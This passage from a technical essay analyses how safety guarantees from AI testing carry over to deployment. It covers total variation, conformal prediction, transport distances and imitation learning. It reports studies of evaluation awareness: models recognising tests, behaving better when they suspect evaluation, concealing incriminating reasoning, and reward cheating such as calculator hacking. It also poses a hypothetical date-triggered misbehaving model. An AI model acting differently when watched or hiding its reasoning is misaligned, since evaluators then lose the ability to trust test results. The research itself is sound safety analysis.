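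An AUROC of 0.89 means that the total variation between the two sets of transcripts is at least 1 − √0.22, or 0.53. Mistaking the AUROC for an accuracy would have given a lower bound of 0.78. By Pinsker's inequality, the KL divergence in either direction is then at least 0.56 nats, so this evidence also rules out the budget of 0.1 nats used in many of the examples above.

Some of the clues may have little to do with testing. When Li and colleagues had six models judge one another's deployment transcripts, which model wrote a transcript explained 11.25% of the variation in scores. All six judges rated Claude Opus 4.5's transcripts as the most deployment-like. The deployment transcripts also came from public collections, which probably differ from any one company's traffic. Such clues are real differences between these two sets, so the bound of 0.53 still holds for them, but a developer's own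 tests and traffic could differ by less or more.

Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, looked for such clues in 37 open-weight models. On 500 of the chat transcripts from the 2025 experiment, the best model had an AUROC of 0.714, against 0.819 for people. On prompts where benchmark-style formatting appeared in both evaluation and deployment cases, the best AUROC fell to 0.622. One model dropped from 0.676 to 0.508, so it had mostly been recognising the format.

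More realistic tests can remove some of the clues that distinguish them from deployment. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), Souly, Kirk and colleagues used their institute's use of Claude Code, a programming assistant, as deployment data. They had a language model summarise each task, then re-created the tasks in a simulated environment. The best judge picked out the simulation 62% of the time when shown a real and a simulated transcript together, and most judges did worse than chance.

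The same judges still found it easier to recognise tests in which a model helps with AI safety research and has a chance to sabotage it. Souly and colleagues point out that this may be unavoidable, because many of the risks they test for arise only in high-stakes work that models probably don't do yet. Even a perfect simulation of such work would differ from today's deployment.

| Experiment | Reported figure | Total variation is at least |
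|---|---|---|
| Needham and colleagues, best model overall | AUROC 0.83 | 0.42 |
| Li and colleagues, best judge | AUROC 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Li and colleagues, weakest judges | AUROC 0.76 | 0.31 |
| Nayan and colleagues, best model on chat transcripts | AUROC 0.714 | 0.24 |
| Nayan and colleagues, best model with format balanced | AUROC 0.622 | 0.13 |
| Souly and colleagues, best judge on re-created tasks | 62% of pairs | 0.13 |

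These conversions treat the reported figures as exact and ignore sampling error, which hardly affects the conclusion for the higher figures. A total variation of 0.1 would cap AUROC at 0.595, and all twelve judges in the *EvalDetectBench* experiment scored well above that. A model's guess depends only on its input, so if the model can tell tests from deployment, the total variation between the two sets of inputs must be at least as large as its success implies. We therefore can't assume that the total variation is small, even if the differences look trivial to a person.

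### What models say about being tested

Developers often track evaluation awareness by counting how often a model's answers mention it. This takes little effort and needs no special questions, but it misses much of the awareness. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of six open-weight models. At the best layer of each model, the classifier separated evaluation prompts from real user prompts with an AUROC above 0.7. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers to test prompts showed no sign of evaluation awareness, and answers to the prompts that looked most test-like in the model's internal activity were barely more likely to mention a test.

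Models can also mention tests less often while getting better at recognizing them. In the UK AISI study, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 raised the possibility of a test in 17.1% of scenarios when it could reason first, compared with 36.3% for the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.5. But when asked directly, the newer model was slightly better at telling sabotage tests from deployment.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often Beam, a language model, mentions being tested during safety tests with how often it does so in deployment traffic. The rates were similar except in a jailbreak test. This comparison is a useful check on realism, but similar rates only show that this one event is about equally likely under P and Q, and total variation could still be large. The report also cautions that a model's silence is no evidence that it is unaware of being tested.

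OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) counts a wider category, reasoning about how the model will be graded, rewarded or monitored, but it also counts only what the model writes down. OpenAI found that Astra is better than its predecessor at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it, so a low count may be less reassuring than it would have been for older models.

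### Recognising a test without behaving differently

Total variation between inputs can be large even when q equals p. Suppose the only difference between test and deployment requests is that every test request carries a header and no deployment request does. Total variation is then 1, and a guesser who reads the header can always tell which setting a request came from, but a model that ignores the header fails equally often in both.

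A model that acts on what it recognises could behave very differently. If it fails exactly when it would guess "deployment", then p is P(B) and q is Q(B). To pass testing with p = 10⁻⁶, it must mistake at most one test in a million for deployment. Total variation and AUROC don't determine how much of deployment it could recognise under that restriction.

Two situations with the same total variation, 0.53, can allow very different values of q. In the first, a single clue appears in 76.5% of deployment cases and 23.5% of tests, which are otherwise alike. No case is more than 3.3 times as common in deployment as in the tests, so q is at most 3.3 × 10⁻⁶. In the second, 53% of deployment cases are of kinds that the tests never contain, so q could reach 0.53. Evaluators worried about deliberate deception would therefore learn more from the share of deployment cases that a model recognises with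 almost no false alarms than from another AUROC.

The evidence on actual behaviour is mixed. Nayan and colleagues gave 35 models harmful requests with different framings. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the original requests, 12.2% when told the situation was real, and 13.2% when told a grader would assess the answer. In a separate experiment on one model with 2,587 pairs of prompts, calling a task hypothetical lowered outright refusals from 16.5% to 10.7%. These models were responding to claims in the prompt, which is weaker evidence than a model changing its behaviour after working out for itself that it is in a test. Across the paper's measures of awareness, only one correlation in 15 was statistically significant.

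More direct evidence comes from tests for scheming, which check whether a model acts covertly against its instructions. According to *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026), a model's explicit reasoning about being evaluated can reduce covert actions in these tests, and removing that reasoning can increase them. Apollo Research tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release and could not rule out that the model's low deception rates were "at least partially driven by its evaluation awareness" (Fortune, *‘I think you’re testing me’*, 2025). Anthropic, Claude's developer, found that the later Claude Sonnet 5 could largely distinguish tests from real use internally, though the company had seen only modest effects on behaviour.

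Recognising that its surroundings are artificial can also make a model look worse than it is. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), a UK AISI study that followed a security incident, distinguishes a model's belief that the services around it are simulated from its belief that someone is testing its alignment. A model that thinks the services are simulated may take harmful actions more freely, whereas one that suspects an alignment test may behave better than usual. Evaluators who know only that a model recognised its surroundings as artificial therefore can't tell which way to correct the measured rate.

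A different response is to bring P closer to Q. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took real ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, kept everything up to a user's message, and had an unreleased model write the next reply. Measured evaluation awareness in these simulations was much closer to the level in live traffic than it was in traditional tests. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) applies the same idea to agents by running them inside the software they would use in deployment rather than an imitation of it.

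Replaying conversations predicted many misbehaviour rates well, with a correlation of 0.91 between the logarithms of predicted and actual rates across 60 comparisons. The largest miss for GPT-5.4 was on calculator hacking, a form of cheating. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later measured 35.2, mainly, it seems, because the replay did not reproduce the live environment closely enough. The prediction was too low by a factor of 21, but the absolute difference was 0.0003. Proving that the total variation distance between simulated and real replies was at most 0.001 would therefore not have ruled out this error.

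### Prediction sets with guaranteed coverage

Total variation is more useful when the guaranteed rate is a few per cent, and conformal prediction is the best-known example. Its simplest form scores each calibration case by how badly the model's prediction missed the true answer. For a new input, it returns the set of all answers whose scores would be below a threshold chosen to reach the target coverage.

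Suppose the calibration cases come from P and the new case comes from Q. Once the calibration data are fixed, whether the prediction set misses the right answer depends only on the new case, so the probability of a miss changes by at most the total variation between P and Q. With a total variation of 0.02, a 95% coverage guarantee falls to 93%. If 2% of new cases come from an unknown source and the rest follow P, coverage is at least 0.98 × 0.95, or 93.1%.

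Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, extended this to data that drift, so that every calibration case may come from a slightly different distribution. The usual proof of coverage requires the cases to be exchangeable, which means that reordering them leaves their joint distribution unchanged. They ask how much the distribution changes when the new case trades places with calibration case i. If d_i is the total variation between the full sequences of scores before and after that swap, and w_i is a weight between 0 and 1 chosen in advance, then

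loss of coverage ≤ Σ w_i d_i / (1 + Σ w_i).

For independent cases, d_i is at most 2TV_i − TV_i², where TV_i is the total variation between case i and the new case. This is the AUROC limit doubled, without its constant, because detecting whether two cases were swapped is the same problem as telling which case came from which distribution. The more general result therefore has a bound on lost coverage that is about twice as large. If the total variation between each calibration case and the new case is 0.02, it guarantees about 91% coverage instead of 93%.

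Weights help most when old data have become unreliable. Suppose there are 1,000 independent calibration cases in time order, and total variation from the new case grows by 0.0005 with each step back, to 0.5 for the oldest. With equal weights, the loss of coverage could be as high as 0.42. If each case has 1% less weight than the next more recent one, the limit falls to 0.094. But the weights then add up to only about 99, so the threshold rests on much less data and the prediction sets will often be wider. When Barber and colleagues tested a weighted method on Australian electricity data, the coverage of ordinary conformal prediction fell far below its 90% target for a substantial stretch, while the weighted version stayed close to the target.

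Their bound compares scores rather than raw data. Two sets of requests may be easy to tell apart by wording or date, with a total variation close to 1, and still produce almost identical scores. Similarly, evaluation awareness doesn't reduce coverage if it leaves the model's errors unchanged. Checking this requires the right answers for some deployment cases, since the scores depend on them.

Even for scores, total variation can be too strict. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) replaces it with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest difference, over all thresholds, between the chance that a calibration score falls below the threshold and the chance that a deployment score does. This works because a prediction set covers the right answer exactly when that answer's score is below a threshold. Suppose calibration scores are equally likely to be 0.000, 0.002 and so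 on up to 0.998, while deployment scores are each 0.001 higher. No score can occur in both distributions, so total variation is 1 and gives no coverage guarantee, but the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is 0.002 and coverage falls by at most that much.

*Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) also starts from the total variation bound, but describes it as impractical to estimate without the probability densities of P and Q. The paper instead bounds the loss of coverage using optimal transport. This approach accounts for how far the scores move and needs only unlabelled data from deployment.

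## When inputs move slightly: transport distances

Suppose a controller relies on a thermometer that reports temperatures to the nearest tenth of a degree. After a faulty recalibration, the thermometer reads 0.01 degrees too high, so 20.1 becomes 20.11. No reading from testing can now occur in deployment. The KL divergence between the testing and deployment distributions is therefore infinite in both directions, and their total variation is 1. Both values would be the same if the error were 1,000 degrees.

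These values depend on the rounding. If the thermometer reported unrounded temperatures, normally distributed with a standard deviation of one degree, the same error would give a KL divergence of only 0.00005 nats. Blanchet and Murthy (2016), in *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport*, give another case in which KL is of no use. Analysts estimating an insurer's risk of ruin often use a continuous random path to approximate reserves that really move in steps.

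### Measuring how far cases move

Transport distances start from a ground distance d(x, y), which measures how far apart two cases are. A coupling of P and Q is a joint distribution of pairs (X, Y) in which X follows P and Y follows Q. We can think of it as a plan for moving each test case X to a deployment case Y. The Wasserstein distance is the average movement under the cheapest plan:

W₁(P, Q) = the minimum, over all couplings, of the average of d(X, Y).

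For the thermometer, one plan moves each reading up by 0.01 degrees, so W₁ is at most 0.01 degrees. No plan has a smaller average movement, because the average movement is always at least the difference between the two average readings, which is also 0.01 degrees.

Total variation is defined similarly, as the smallest possible probability that X and Y differ at all, so a movement of 0.01 degrees counts as much as one of 1,000 degrees. *On choosing and bounding probability metrics* gives both definitions.

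Blanchet and Murthy note that any coupling, even a poor one, gives a valid upper limit on the transport distance. A developer who ran the old and new thermometers side by side could get such a limit by averaging the absolute differences between their readings. The limit has the same units as the ground distance, so a value of 0.01 is meaningless without a unit.

A limit on W₁ is most useful for a loss that changes gradually. A loss has Lipschitz constant L if moving the input by a distance d never changes the loss by more than Ld. For any coupling, the average of ℓ(Y) − ℓ(X) is then at most L times the average distance between X and Y, so

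|E_Q[ℓ] − E_P[ℓ]| ≤ L × W₁(P, Q).

If the controller's loss changes by at most 5 per degree, the thermometer error changes the average loss by at most 0.05. The loss can be unbounded and, unlike under a KL limit, can have a heavy tail, because moving a case far enough to reach an enormous loss uses up the transport budget.

L is hard to find. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) gets it by multiplying a limit on how fast the loss changes with the prediction by a certified limit on how fast the prediction changes with the input. *TRACE* (2026) treats the exact constant for a neural network as intractable, so it uses a high quantile of the slopes measured on held-out examples. The quantile leaves out the steepest cases, so the result is an estimate and not a guarantee.

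### Why rare failures need a margin

A failure indicator is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. If readings vary continuously, it jumps from 0 to 1 at the edge of the failure set, where two readings can be arbitrarily close. The indicator therefore has no finite Lipschitz constant L, so the average-loss guarantee does not constrain q.

A weaker guarantee allows for a margin. Let A_ε be the set of cases that are failures or lie within ε of one. If a deployment case Y is a failure, then either its partner X was in A_ε or the pair is more than ε apart. By Markov's inequality, the probability of a movement longer than ε is at most the average movement divided by ε. Hence

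Q(A) ≤ P(A_ε) + W₁/ε.

With W₁ = 0.001 and ε = 0.1, the added term is 0.01. Suppose the system fails on one test case in a million, and no other test case comes within 0.1 of a failure. The bound is then 0.010001, about 10,000 times the tested rate. For the added term to be at most one in a million, W₁ would have to be at most 10⁻⁷.

A better derivation would not tighten the margin bound much, because an average movement of 0.001 allows 99% of cases to stay still while 1% move by 0.1, and all of that 1% could become failures. Blanchet and Murthy prove that finding the worst case under a transport budget reduces to a search over one number, as it did for KL. For a failure set, the worst Q moves the cases nearest to failure first, until the budget runs out. If the distances from test cases to the nearest failure are spread evenly between 0 and 1, q can reach 0.045 with a budget of 0.001, while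 the margin bound with the best ε gives 0.063.

The thermometer really shifts every reading by the same small amount, which is a much stronger fact than a small average. If no case can move further than ε, the probability of a longer movement is zero and the added term disappears:

Q(A) ≤ P(A_ε).

This is a limit on W_∞, the smallest cap on individual movement that some coupling satisfies. If two test readings in a million are failures or lie within 0.01 degrees of a failure, q is at most 2 × 10⁻⁶ after the recalibration. If we knew only that W₁ = 0.01 and used the same margin, the added term would be 1 and the bound would not constrain q. To use the stronger bound, developers have to count near misses as well as failures in testing, so they need to know how close each case came to failing.

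### Small movements everywhere, large ones rarely

Now suppose the thermometer also malfunctions once in 100,000 readings and reports a million degrees. This raises W₁ from 0.01 to about 10, and W_∞ to nearly a million, although 99.999% of readings are still almost right.

The Lévy–Prokhorov distance deals with such mixtures. In the form that Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts*, use, the assumption has two parameters: some coupling moves at most a share ρ of cases further than ε. They prove that this describes exactly the shifts one can make by moving every case up to ε and then replacing a share ρ with anything at all. Setting ε to 0 leaves total variation, and setting ρ to 0 leaves the cap on individual movement. The argument for the margin bound now gives

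Q(A) ≤ P(A_ε) + ρ.

For the malfunctioning thermometer, ε is 0.01 degrees and ρ is 10⁻⁵, so q is at most 1.2 × 10⁻⁵. The older definition in *On choosing and bounding probability metrics* uses a single number for both ε and ρ. Keeping them separate seems better for a safety case, because ε is a distance and ρ is a probability.

Aolaritei and colleagues apply the assumption to conformal prediction, and their guarantee needs only the calibration scores. To keep 90% coverage, they take the threshold that covers a fraction 0.9 + ρ of the calibration cases, add ε, and correct slightly for the finite sample. If ρ is 0.1 or more, no finite threshold is enough. Rahaman and colleagues make the same adjustments for ρ and ε in their route planner.

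Aolaritei and colleagues tested the method by adding noise to every pixel of test images and replacing up to 5% of the labels with neighbouring ones. Ordinary conformal prediction lost more coverage as the changes grew, while the adjusted sets still met their 90% target. A method based on chi-squared divergence also met the target. Its sets were much larger on handwritten digits and about the same size on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs.

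They also used iWildCam, a set of wildlife photographs in which the test images come from cameras in new places. Reaching 90% coverage on these images required sets of about seven species or other classes out of 182. Sets of that size are usable under a real shift, but they chose ε and ρ using coverage on the shifted images themselves. A developer would have to choose these values before seeing labelled deployment data, and the paper leaves automating that choice to future work.

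The noise experiments also had a gap. Turning an assumption about images into one about scores requires multiplying ε by the score's Lipschitz constant. The researchers' estimate of that constant was too loose to be useful, so they set it to 2 by hand. This worked in every test, but the theorem doesn't guarantee coverage for a constant chosen this way.

### Certified robustness

The bound P(A_ε) can be hard to evaluate for a neural network, since a correctly classified image may have a misclassified one very close to it that no test would find by chance. Research on certified robustness tries to rule this out one input at a time. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, explain the cheapest method. A classifier gives each class a score and picks the highest. If the scores together have Lipschitz constant L in ordinary Euclidean distance, the prediction can't change within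 a radius of

(highest score − second-highest score)/(L√2).

With L = 1 and a lead of 0.5, this radius is 0.35. Computing it takes a single run of the network, but L has to be known and small. Designers therefore build networks from layers that never increase distances and train them to give the right class a large lead.

Certified accuracy at radius ε is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and whose certified radius is at least ε. If moving an input by up to ε doesn't change its correct label, none of these inputs lies in A_ε. P(A_ε) is therefore at most one minus the certified accuracy, and so is the error rate after any shift that moves no input further than ε.

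*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled this approach to a network with two billion parameters. On ImageNet, the network classified 57.0% of images correctly, and 41.2% correctly with a certificate at radius 36/255. A separately trained version had 41.0% ordinary accuracy and 22.4% certified accuracy at radius 1, compared with 14.2% certified accuracy for an earlier network of this kind. Larger networks did better, so these figures will probably rise.

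Still, a certified accuracy of 41.2% only guarantees an error rate of at most 58.8%, which can't support a claim about one-in-a-million failures. A change as large as the smaller radius, spread evenly over an image with 150,000 colour values, also shifts each value by only about a tenth of one step on the usual scale of 0 to 255.

Brau and colleagues add that a certificate shows that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct, and that software can get the calculation wrong. In one demonstration, a flawed certifier certified 98.42% of test digits as robust at a radius of 1.58, but attackers could find misclassified images within that radius for most of them. The attention layers in language models, which let each token draw on others, have no finite Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer (the usual architecture for language models) with certificates at radii comparable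 to those of image networks.

### What counts as near for text

The choice of ground distance is obvious for a thermometer but less so for text. One option for text is edit distance, the number of characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into another. Two different texts are at least one edit apart, so even a failure indicator has a Lipschitz constant of 1, and q ≤ p + W₁. *Statistical Aspects of Wasserstein Distances* (2018) reviews general bounds of this kind, which use the smallest gap between outcomes. But a single typo in every request makes W₁ equal to 1, and the bound then no longer limits q.

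Certificates can do better for individual texts. In *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025) trained small classifiers to sort news articles by topic. The most accurate one was right on 74.8% of articles. It had a certificate against any one-character edit on 38.8% of articles, and against any two on 13.9%. Trying every possible single edit showed that 62.1% were safe, so the one-edit certificates missed over a third of the safe articles. The method doesn't yet cover transformers, partly because they group characters into tokens before processing them.

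Edit distance is also a poor guide to risk. Changing "now safe for children" to "not safe for children" takes one edit, while a harmless paraphrase may take fifty. Many researchers therefore prefer to compare embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes for a text, so that related texts get similar lists. The usual comparison is cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two lists, treated as vectors, point in the same direction.

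Embeddings can place texts with opposite meanings close together. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) argues that similarity mainly reflects topic, which "The horse is white" and "The horse is not white" share. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives the example of a long sentence saying that additional funding "may be available". Changing this to "may very well be available" produced a sentence with a similarity of 0.96 to the original. Also negating one of the two sentences raised the similarity to 0.98. For embeddings scaled to length 1, these similarities correspond to distances of 0.28 and 0.20, so a margin wide enough to allow the harmless rewording would also allow the negation.

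Defenders of embeddings reply that embeddings do encode negation, but cosine similarity fails to use it. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) reports that in models that embed both images and text, adding "not" moved a text's embedding by about 31% of its length, in a fairly consistent direction across concepts. Using that direction to rank images by whether they lacked the concept gave an AUROC of 0.70, which is better than chance but far from reliable.

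Another reply is that training can repair the distance. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) trained an embedding model further on artificial examples of negation and hedging. The model improved significantly on negation tests, and its performance on general tests remained comparable. *TRACE* offers a more formal defence. If an embedding stretches or shrinks distances only within fixed factors, the Wasserstein distance between embeddings gives upper and lower bounds on the distance between the original inputs. This is sound, but it assumes that the distance between the original inputs already tracks risk.

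Embedding distances can also be useful without any guarantee, for example as a training signal, which can help even if it is sometimes wrong. In *ReCAPA*, Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2026) train agents partly by reducing a transport distance between the embeddings of an agent's actions and those of its instructions.

A safety guarantee requires more than better scores on negation tests, because negation is only one of many small changes that can matter. Hilton gives the example of a model that behaves well until it believes the year is 2032, and changing one digit of a date could be enough to make it misbehave. The margin bound holds for any distance, but with a poorly chosen one, a large share of ordinary requests may lie within ε of a failure. P(A_ε) is then large, even if the model handled every test request well.

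## Long sequences of decisions

The examples so far have mostly treated a case as a single request and answer, where the answer either fails or doesn't. An AI agent that manages a server for a month takes thousands of actions, and each one affects what it sees next. If it deletes the wrong directory on the first day, it may spend the rest of the month in situations that nobody tested.

When an agent makes a long sequence of decisions, a case is a whole history of everything the agent observed and did, in order. P is the distribution of histories that a trusted policy produces, such as a human demonstrator's. Q is the distribution that the deployed policy produces in the same environment, and p and q are the chances that a history contains a failure under P and Q respectively. The earlier bounds all apply to these distributions. But developers can usually compare two policies only one step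 at a time, so they need to know how the differences at each step add up over a whole history.

Suppose a policy imitates a demonstrator and, in situations the demonstrator would get into, picks a wrong action once in 1,000 steps on average. If the first mistake leads somewhere unfamiliar and the policy errs at every step from then on, the expected number of mistakes over 1,000 steps is 368, rather than the one expected if the policy stayed in familiar situations. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) recounts a 2010 proof by Ross and Bagnell that if the error rate on the demonstrator's histories is ε, the total error over T steps is at most T²ε. In this example the bound is 1,000, so it does not rule out a mistake at every step.

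### The chain rule for KL

The probability of a history is the product of the probabilities of its steps, each given what came before. The log of Q(h)/P(h) for a history h is therefore a sum with one term per step. KL(Q‖P) is the average of this sum over histories drawn from Q. If we average each term over the next step first and over the earlier steps afterwards, we get

KL(Q‖P) = Σₜ E_Q[KL between Q's and P's distributions for step t, given the history so far].

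Both policies act in the same environment, so the terms for the environment's responses cancel and only the choice of actions contributes to the sum. If the environment also changes, its terms are no longer zero and must be included.

This average is over histories from Q, the deployed policy. KL(P‖Q) averages over histories from P instead, and the two divergences can differ greatly. Suppose a dangerous first action has probability 0.0001 under the demonstrator, P, and 0.01 under the imitator, Q. After that action, the KL divergence between the policies is 5 nats in either direction at each of the next 100 steps. After any other first action, the policies agree. The later steps add 0.05 nats to KL(P‖Q) and 5 nats to KL(Q‖P). With the first step included, the totals are about 0.06 and 5.04 nats.

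A developer who has only the demonstrator's histories might compute KL(Q‖P) at each step of those histories and add up the steps. The total is about 0.09 nats, which is far below the 5.04 nats that the KL bound requires and isn't the divergence between whole histories in either direction.

### Adding up total variation and Hellinger distance

Total variation also adds up over steps, but only as an upper limit. If both policies run side by side, with their choices made to match as often as possible, then at each step where they have agreed so far, they differ with a probability equal to the total variation between their next choices. The chance that they ever differ is at most the sum of these probabilities, and the total variation between whole histories is at most that chance.

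Suppose the KL divergence between the policies is 0.001 nats at each of 1,000 steps. By the chain rule, the total is 1 nat, so Pinsker's inequality gives an upper bound of 0.71 on total variation. Applying the inequality at each step gives a bound of 0.022 per step, and these add up to 22, which is useless because total variation never exceeds 1. Over T such steps, converting to total variation before adding makes the bound √T times larger.

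The bound is loose mostly because it adds total variations, and Pinsker's inequality makes it only slightly looser. If 1,000 steps are independent normal variables, each with its mean shifted by 0.0447 standard deviations (0.001 nats), the exact total variation is 0.018 per step, so the sum is still 18. Adding treats every small difference as a separate chance for the policies to diverge permanently, but the evidence distinguishing them grows only with the square root of the number of steps.

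Squared Hellinger distance, H², avoids this problem. For independent steps, the sum of square roots in its definition is the product of the sums for the individual steps. So

1 − H² = (1 − H₁²)(1 − H₂²)…(1 − H_T²),

and H² is never more than the sum of the per-step values. In the normal example each step contributes 0.00025, and the product gives H² = 0.221 for the whole history.

| Method for the 1,000 normal steps | Limit on total variation |
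|---|---|
| Pinsker's inequality at each step, then add | 22.4 |
| Exact total variation at each step, then add | 17.8 |
| Add KL, then apply Pinsker's inequality | 0.707 |
| Combine Hellinger distances, then convert | 0.627 |
| True value | 0.520 |

When later steps depend on earlier ones, H² is still a sum over steps, but with different weights. *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* (Liu, Wei and Zimmert, 2026) uses an identity that weights the per-step H² after each partial history by the square root of the product of that history's probabilities under P and Q. A history therefore counts only to the extent that both policies reach it, so Hellinger distance is useful when the available data come from the wrong policy.

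Adding the per-step total variations can still be the better choice when the deployed policy occasionally takes an action that the trusted policy never takes. Suppose this happens with probability 0.001 at each of 1,000 steps, and the policies otherwise match. KL(Q‖P) is infinite. The per-step total variations add up to 1, and the true total variation between the full sequences is 0.632.

Some published guarantees convert KL divergence to total variation at every step. Goodall and Belardinelli (2024), in *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments*, study an agent that simulates its next n steps in a learned model of its environment and hands control to a safer backup policy if a violation looks too likely. For an estimate of the violation probability accurate to within ε, their theorem requires the KL divergence between the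 model and reality to be at most ε²/(2n²) nats at every step. With n = 100 and ε = 0.1, that is 5 × 10⁻⁷ nats. Adding the KL divergences before applying Pinsker's inequality would allow 5 × 10⁻⁵ nats per step, a hundred times as much, for the same accuracy.

For rare failures, it is still best to use KL directly rather than convert it to total variation. If the trusted policy P fails in one history in a million, a KL(Q‖P) of 1 nat for the whole history limits the failure probability q under Q to 0.095, compared with 0.71 after conversion. But this KL is a total over all the steps. To guarantee q ≤ 10⁻⁵, it can be at most 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ nats, which over 1,000 steps is an average of only 1.4 × 10⁻⁸ nats per step.

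### What training on demonstrations controls

The simplest way to imitate a demonstrator is behaviour cloning, which trains a policy to predict the demonstrator's next action from recorded histories. The excess log loss over a whole history is KL(P‖Q), just as it is for a language model that imitates a demonstrator's answers.

*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) uses this to study models trained only on successful attempts. If the trained model's excess loss is Δ, its success rate differs from the ideal imitator's by at most √(MΔ/2). The factor M accounts for lucky events in the environment that may have helped those attempts succeed. The imitator cannot repeat that luck, so it may visit some states more often than the training data did. In text generation, the environment only appends the chosen token, so M = 1, and an excess loss of 0.02 nats per answer keeps the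 success rate within 0.1 of the ideal imitator's. The formula doesn't include the answer's length, but for a 1,000-token answer, 0.02 nats is an average of only 0.00002 nats per token.

That guarantee is reasonable for success rates, but not for rare failures. In the example where a policy does something completely new once in 1,000 steps, the excess loss is also almost exactly 0.001 nats per step, or 1 nat in total, but the policy does the new thing in 63% of histories. If that action is a failure, q is 0.63, even though the demonstrator never fails.

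*Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (Ke, Choudhury and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a racing driver who passes an obstacle sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right. A cloned policy whose steering can only vary around a single average direction covers both choices by aiming between them, and hits the obstacle. This again happens because KL(P‖Q) hardly penalises the policy for adding actions the driver never takes. Minimising KL(Q‖P) would make the policy settle on one side. But by the chain rule, computing KL(Q‖P) requires the driver's action probabilities in situations the learner gets into, so the paper proposes methods that query the driver during training.

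### From demonstrations to a bound on failures

Hellinger distance offers a way to bound q from the demonstrator's histories alone. It is symmetric, so a limit obtained under P also applies under Q. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that log-loss training controls it for whole histories, whatever their length. (Their squared distance is twice the H² used here.)

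The argument is short when there is a finite list of N candidate policies that includes the demonstrator's. Take a candidate Q at squared distance H² from P. For one demonstrated history, the average of √(Q(h)/P(h)) under P is 1 − H². For n independent demonstrations, the average of the product is (1 − H²)ⁿ. By Markov's inequality, the chance that Q fits the demonstrations at least as well as the true policy is therefore at most (1 − H²)ⁿ, which is no more than e^(−nH²). Log-loss training picks the candidate that fits best. With probability at least 1 − δ, that candidate satisfies

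H² ≤ ln(N/δ)/n.

No such limit holds for KL(P‖Q) without further assumptions. If the demonstrator does something once in a million histories, 10,000 demonstrations will probably not include it. A candidate that gives it probability zero may then fit the data perfectly, but that zero makes KL(P‖Q) infinite while barely changing H².

Applied to failing histories, the two-outcome step gives (√q − √p)² ≤ 2H², so

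q ≤ (√p + H√2)².

With a million candidates, 10,000 demonstrations and 99% confidence, H² is at most 0.0018. If the demonstrator fails in one history in a million, the imitator fails in at most 0.38% of histories. A bound derived from total variation would be weaker, at 6.1%, because it is of order H rather than H².

As with any Hellinger limit, a smaller p hardly tightens the bound. Lowering p from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹² only reduces the bound from 0.38% to 0.37%. The developers would need about 7.9 million demonstrations to guarantee q ≤ 10⁻⁵.

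One could instead convert the Hellinger limit into a limit on KL(Q‖P), but this requires a cap on the density ratio of whole histories. Liu and colleagues show that if no history is more than e^b times as likely under Q as under P, the conversion multiplies the limit by a factor proportional to b. If each action is at most 1.1 times as likely under the imitator, b is 95 over 1,000 steps, and the H² of 0.0018 becomes a KL limit of about 0.35 nats. The resulting bound on q is 3.6%, nearly ten times the bound obtained directly from the Hellinger limit.

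These results seem to conflict with the T²ε bound, under which errors multiply over long histories. The apparent conflict can be explained when the demonstrator never acts at random. The demonstrator and the imitator then produce the same history until they first disagree, so the chance that they ever disagree is the same whichever one is acting. A limit on that chance also limits the expected loss from everything that goes wrong after the first mistake. Foster and colleagues use this to prove that average reward falls by at most 8RH², where R is the largest total reward in a history. If the demonstrator acts at random, the loss can be proportional to H instead, and they prove that no method avoids this in general.

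Length can still matter indirectly. The logarithm of the number of candidate policies grows with T if each step has separate parameters, but language models use the same parameters at every step. R may also grow with T. Foster and colleagues trained imitators of neural-network experts on tasks of different lengths. The gap between imitator and expert did not grow significantly with length in a walking simulation or an Atari game. It did grow in a task that required closing brackets in the right order, apparently because longer sequences needed a more complex policy.

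The assumption that the demonstrator is on the list is harder to defend, since a human demonstrator won't exactly match any neural network. Foster and colleagues show that if the chi-squared divergence of P from the distribution of some candidate's histories is small, the guarantee still holds, with an extra term that doesn't depend on the length of the sequence. If we know only that some candidate has a low error rate per step, the extra loss can again grow with the number of steps.

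### Controlling the reverse direction by distillation

In October 2026, Liu and colleagues studied the direction of KL divergence that matters for rare failures. They looked at distillation, in which developers train a student model to imitate a teacher model, usually a larger one. The student may be too small to reproduce everything the teacher does. With the student as Q and the teacher as P, the student can drop some of the teacher's behaviour and still have a low KL(Q‖P), as long as it rarely does things the teacher would avoid.

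A teacher model can report its probabilities, which a human demonstrator cannot. Suppose it reveals its full distribution over actions at each step of n histories. Liu and colleagues give methods that return a student satisfying

KL(Q‖P) ≤ a constant × B × (L* + ln(N/δ)/n),

where L* is the lowest KL(Q‖P) that any of the N candidate students can achieve. They also prove that no method can improve on the factor B in the second term, or on the one multiplying L* while keeping the second term this small.

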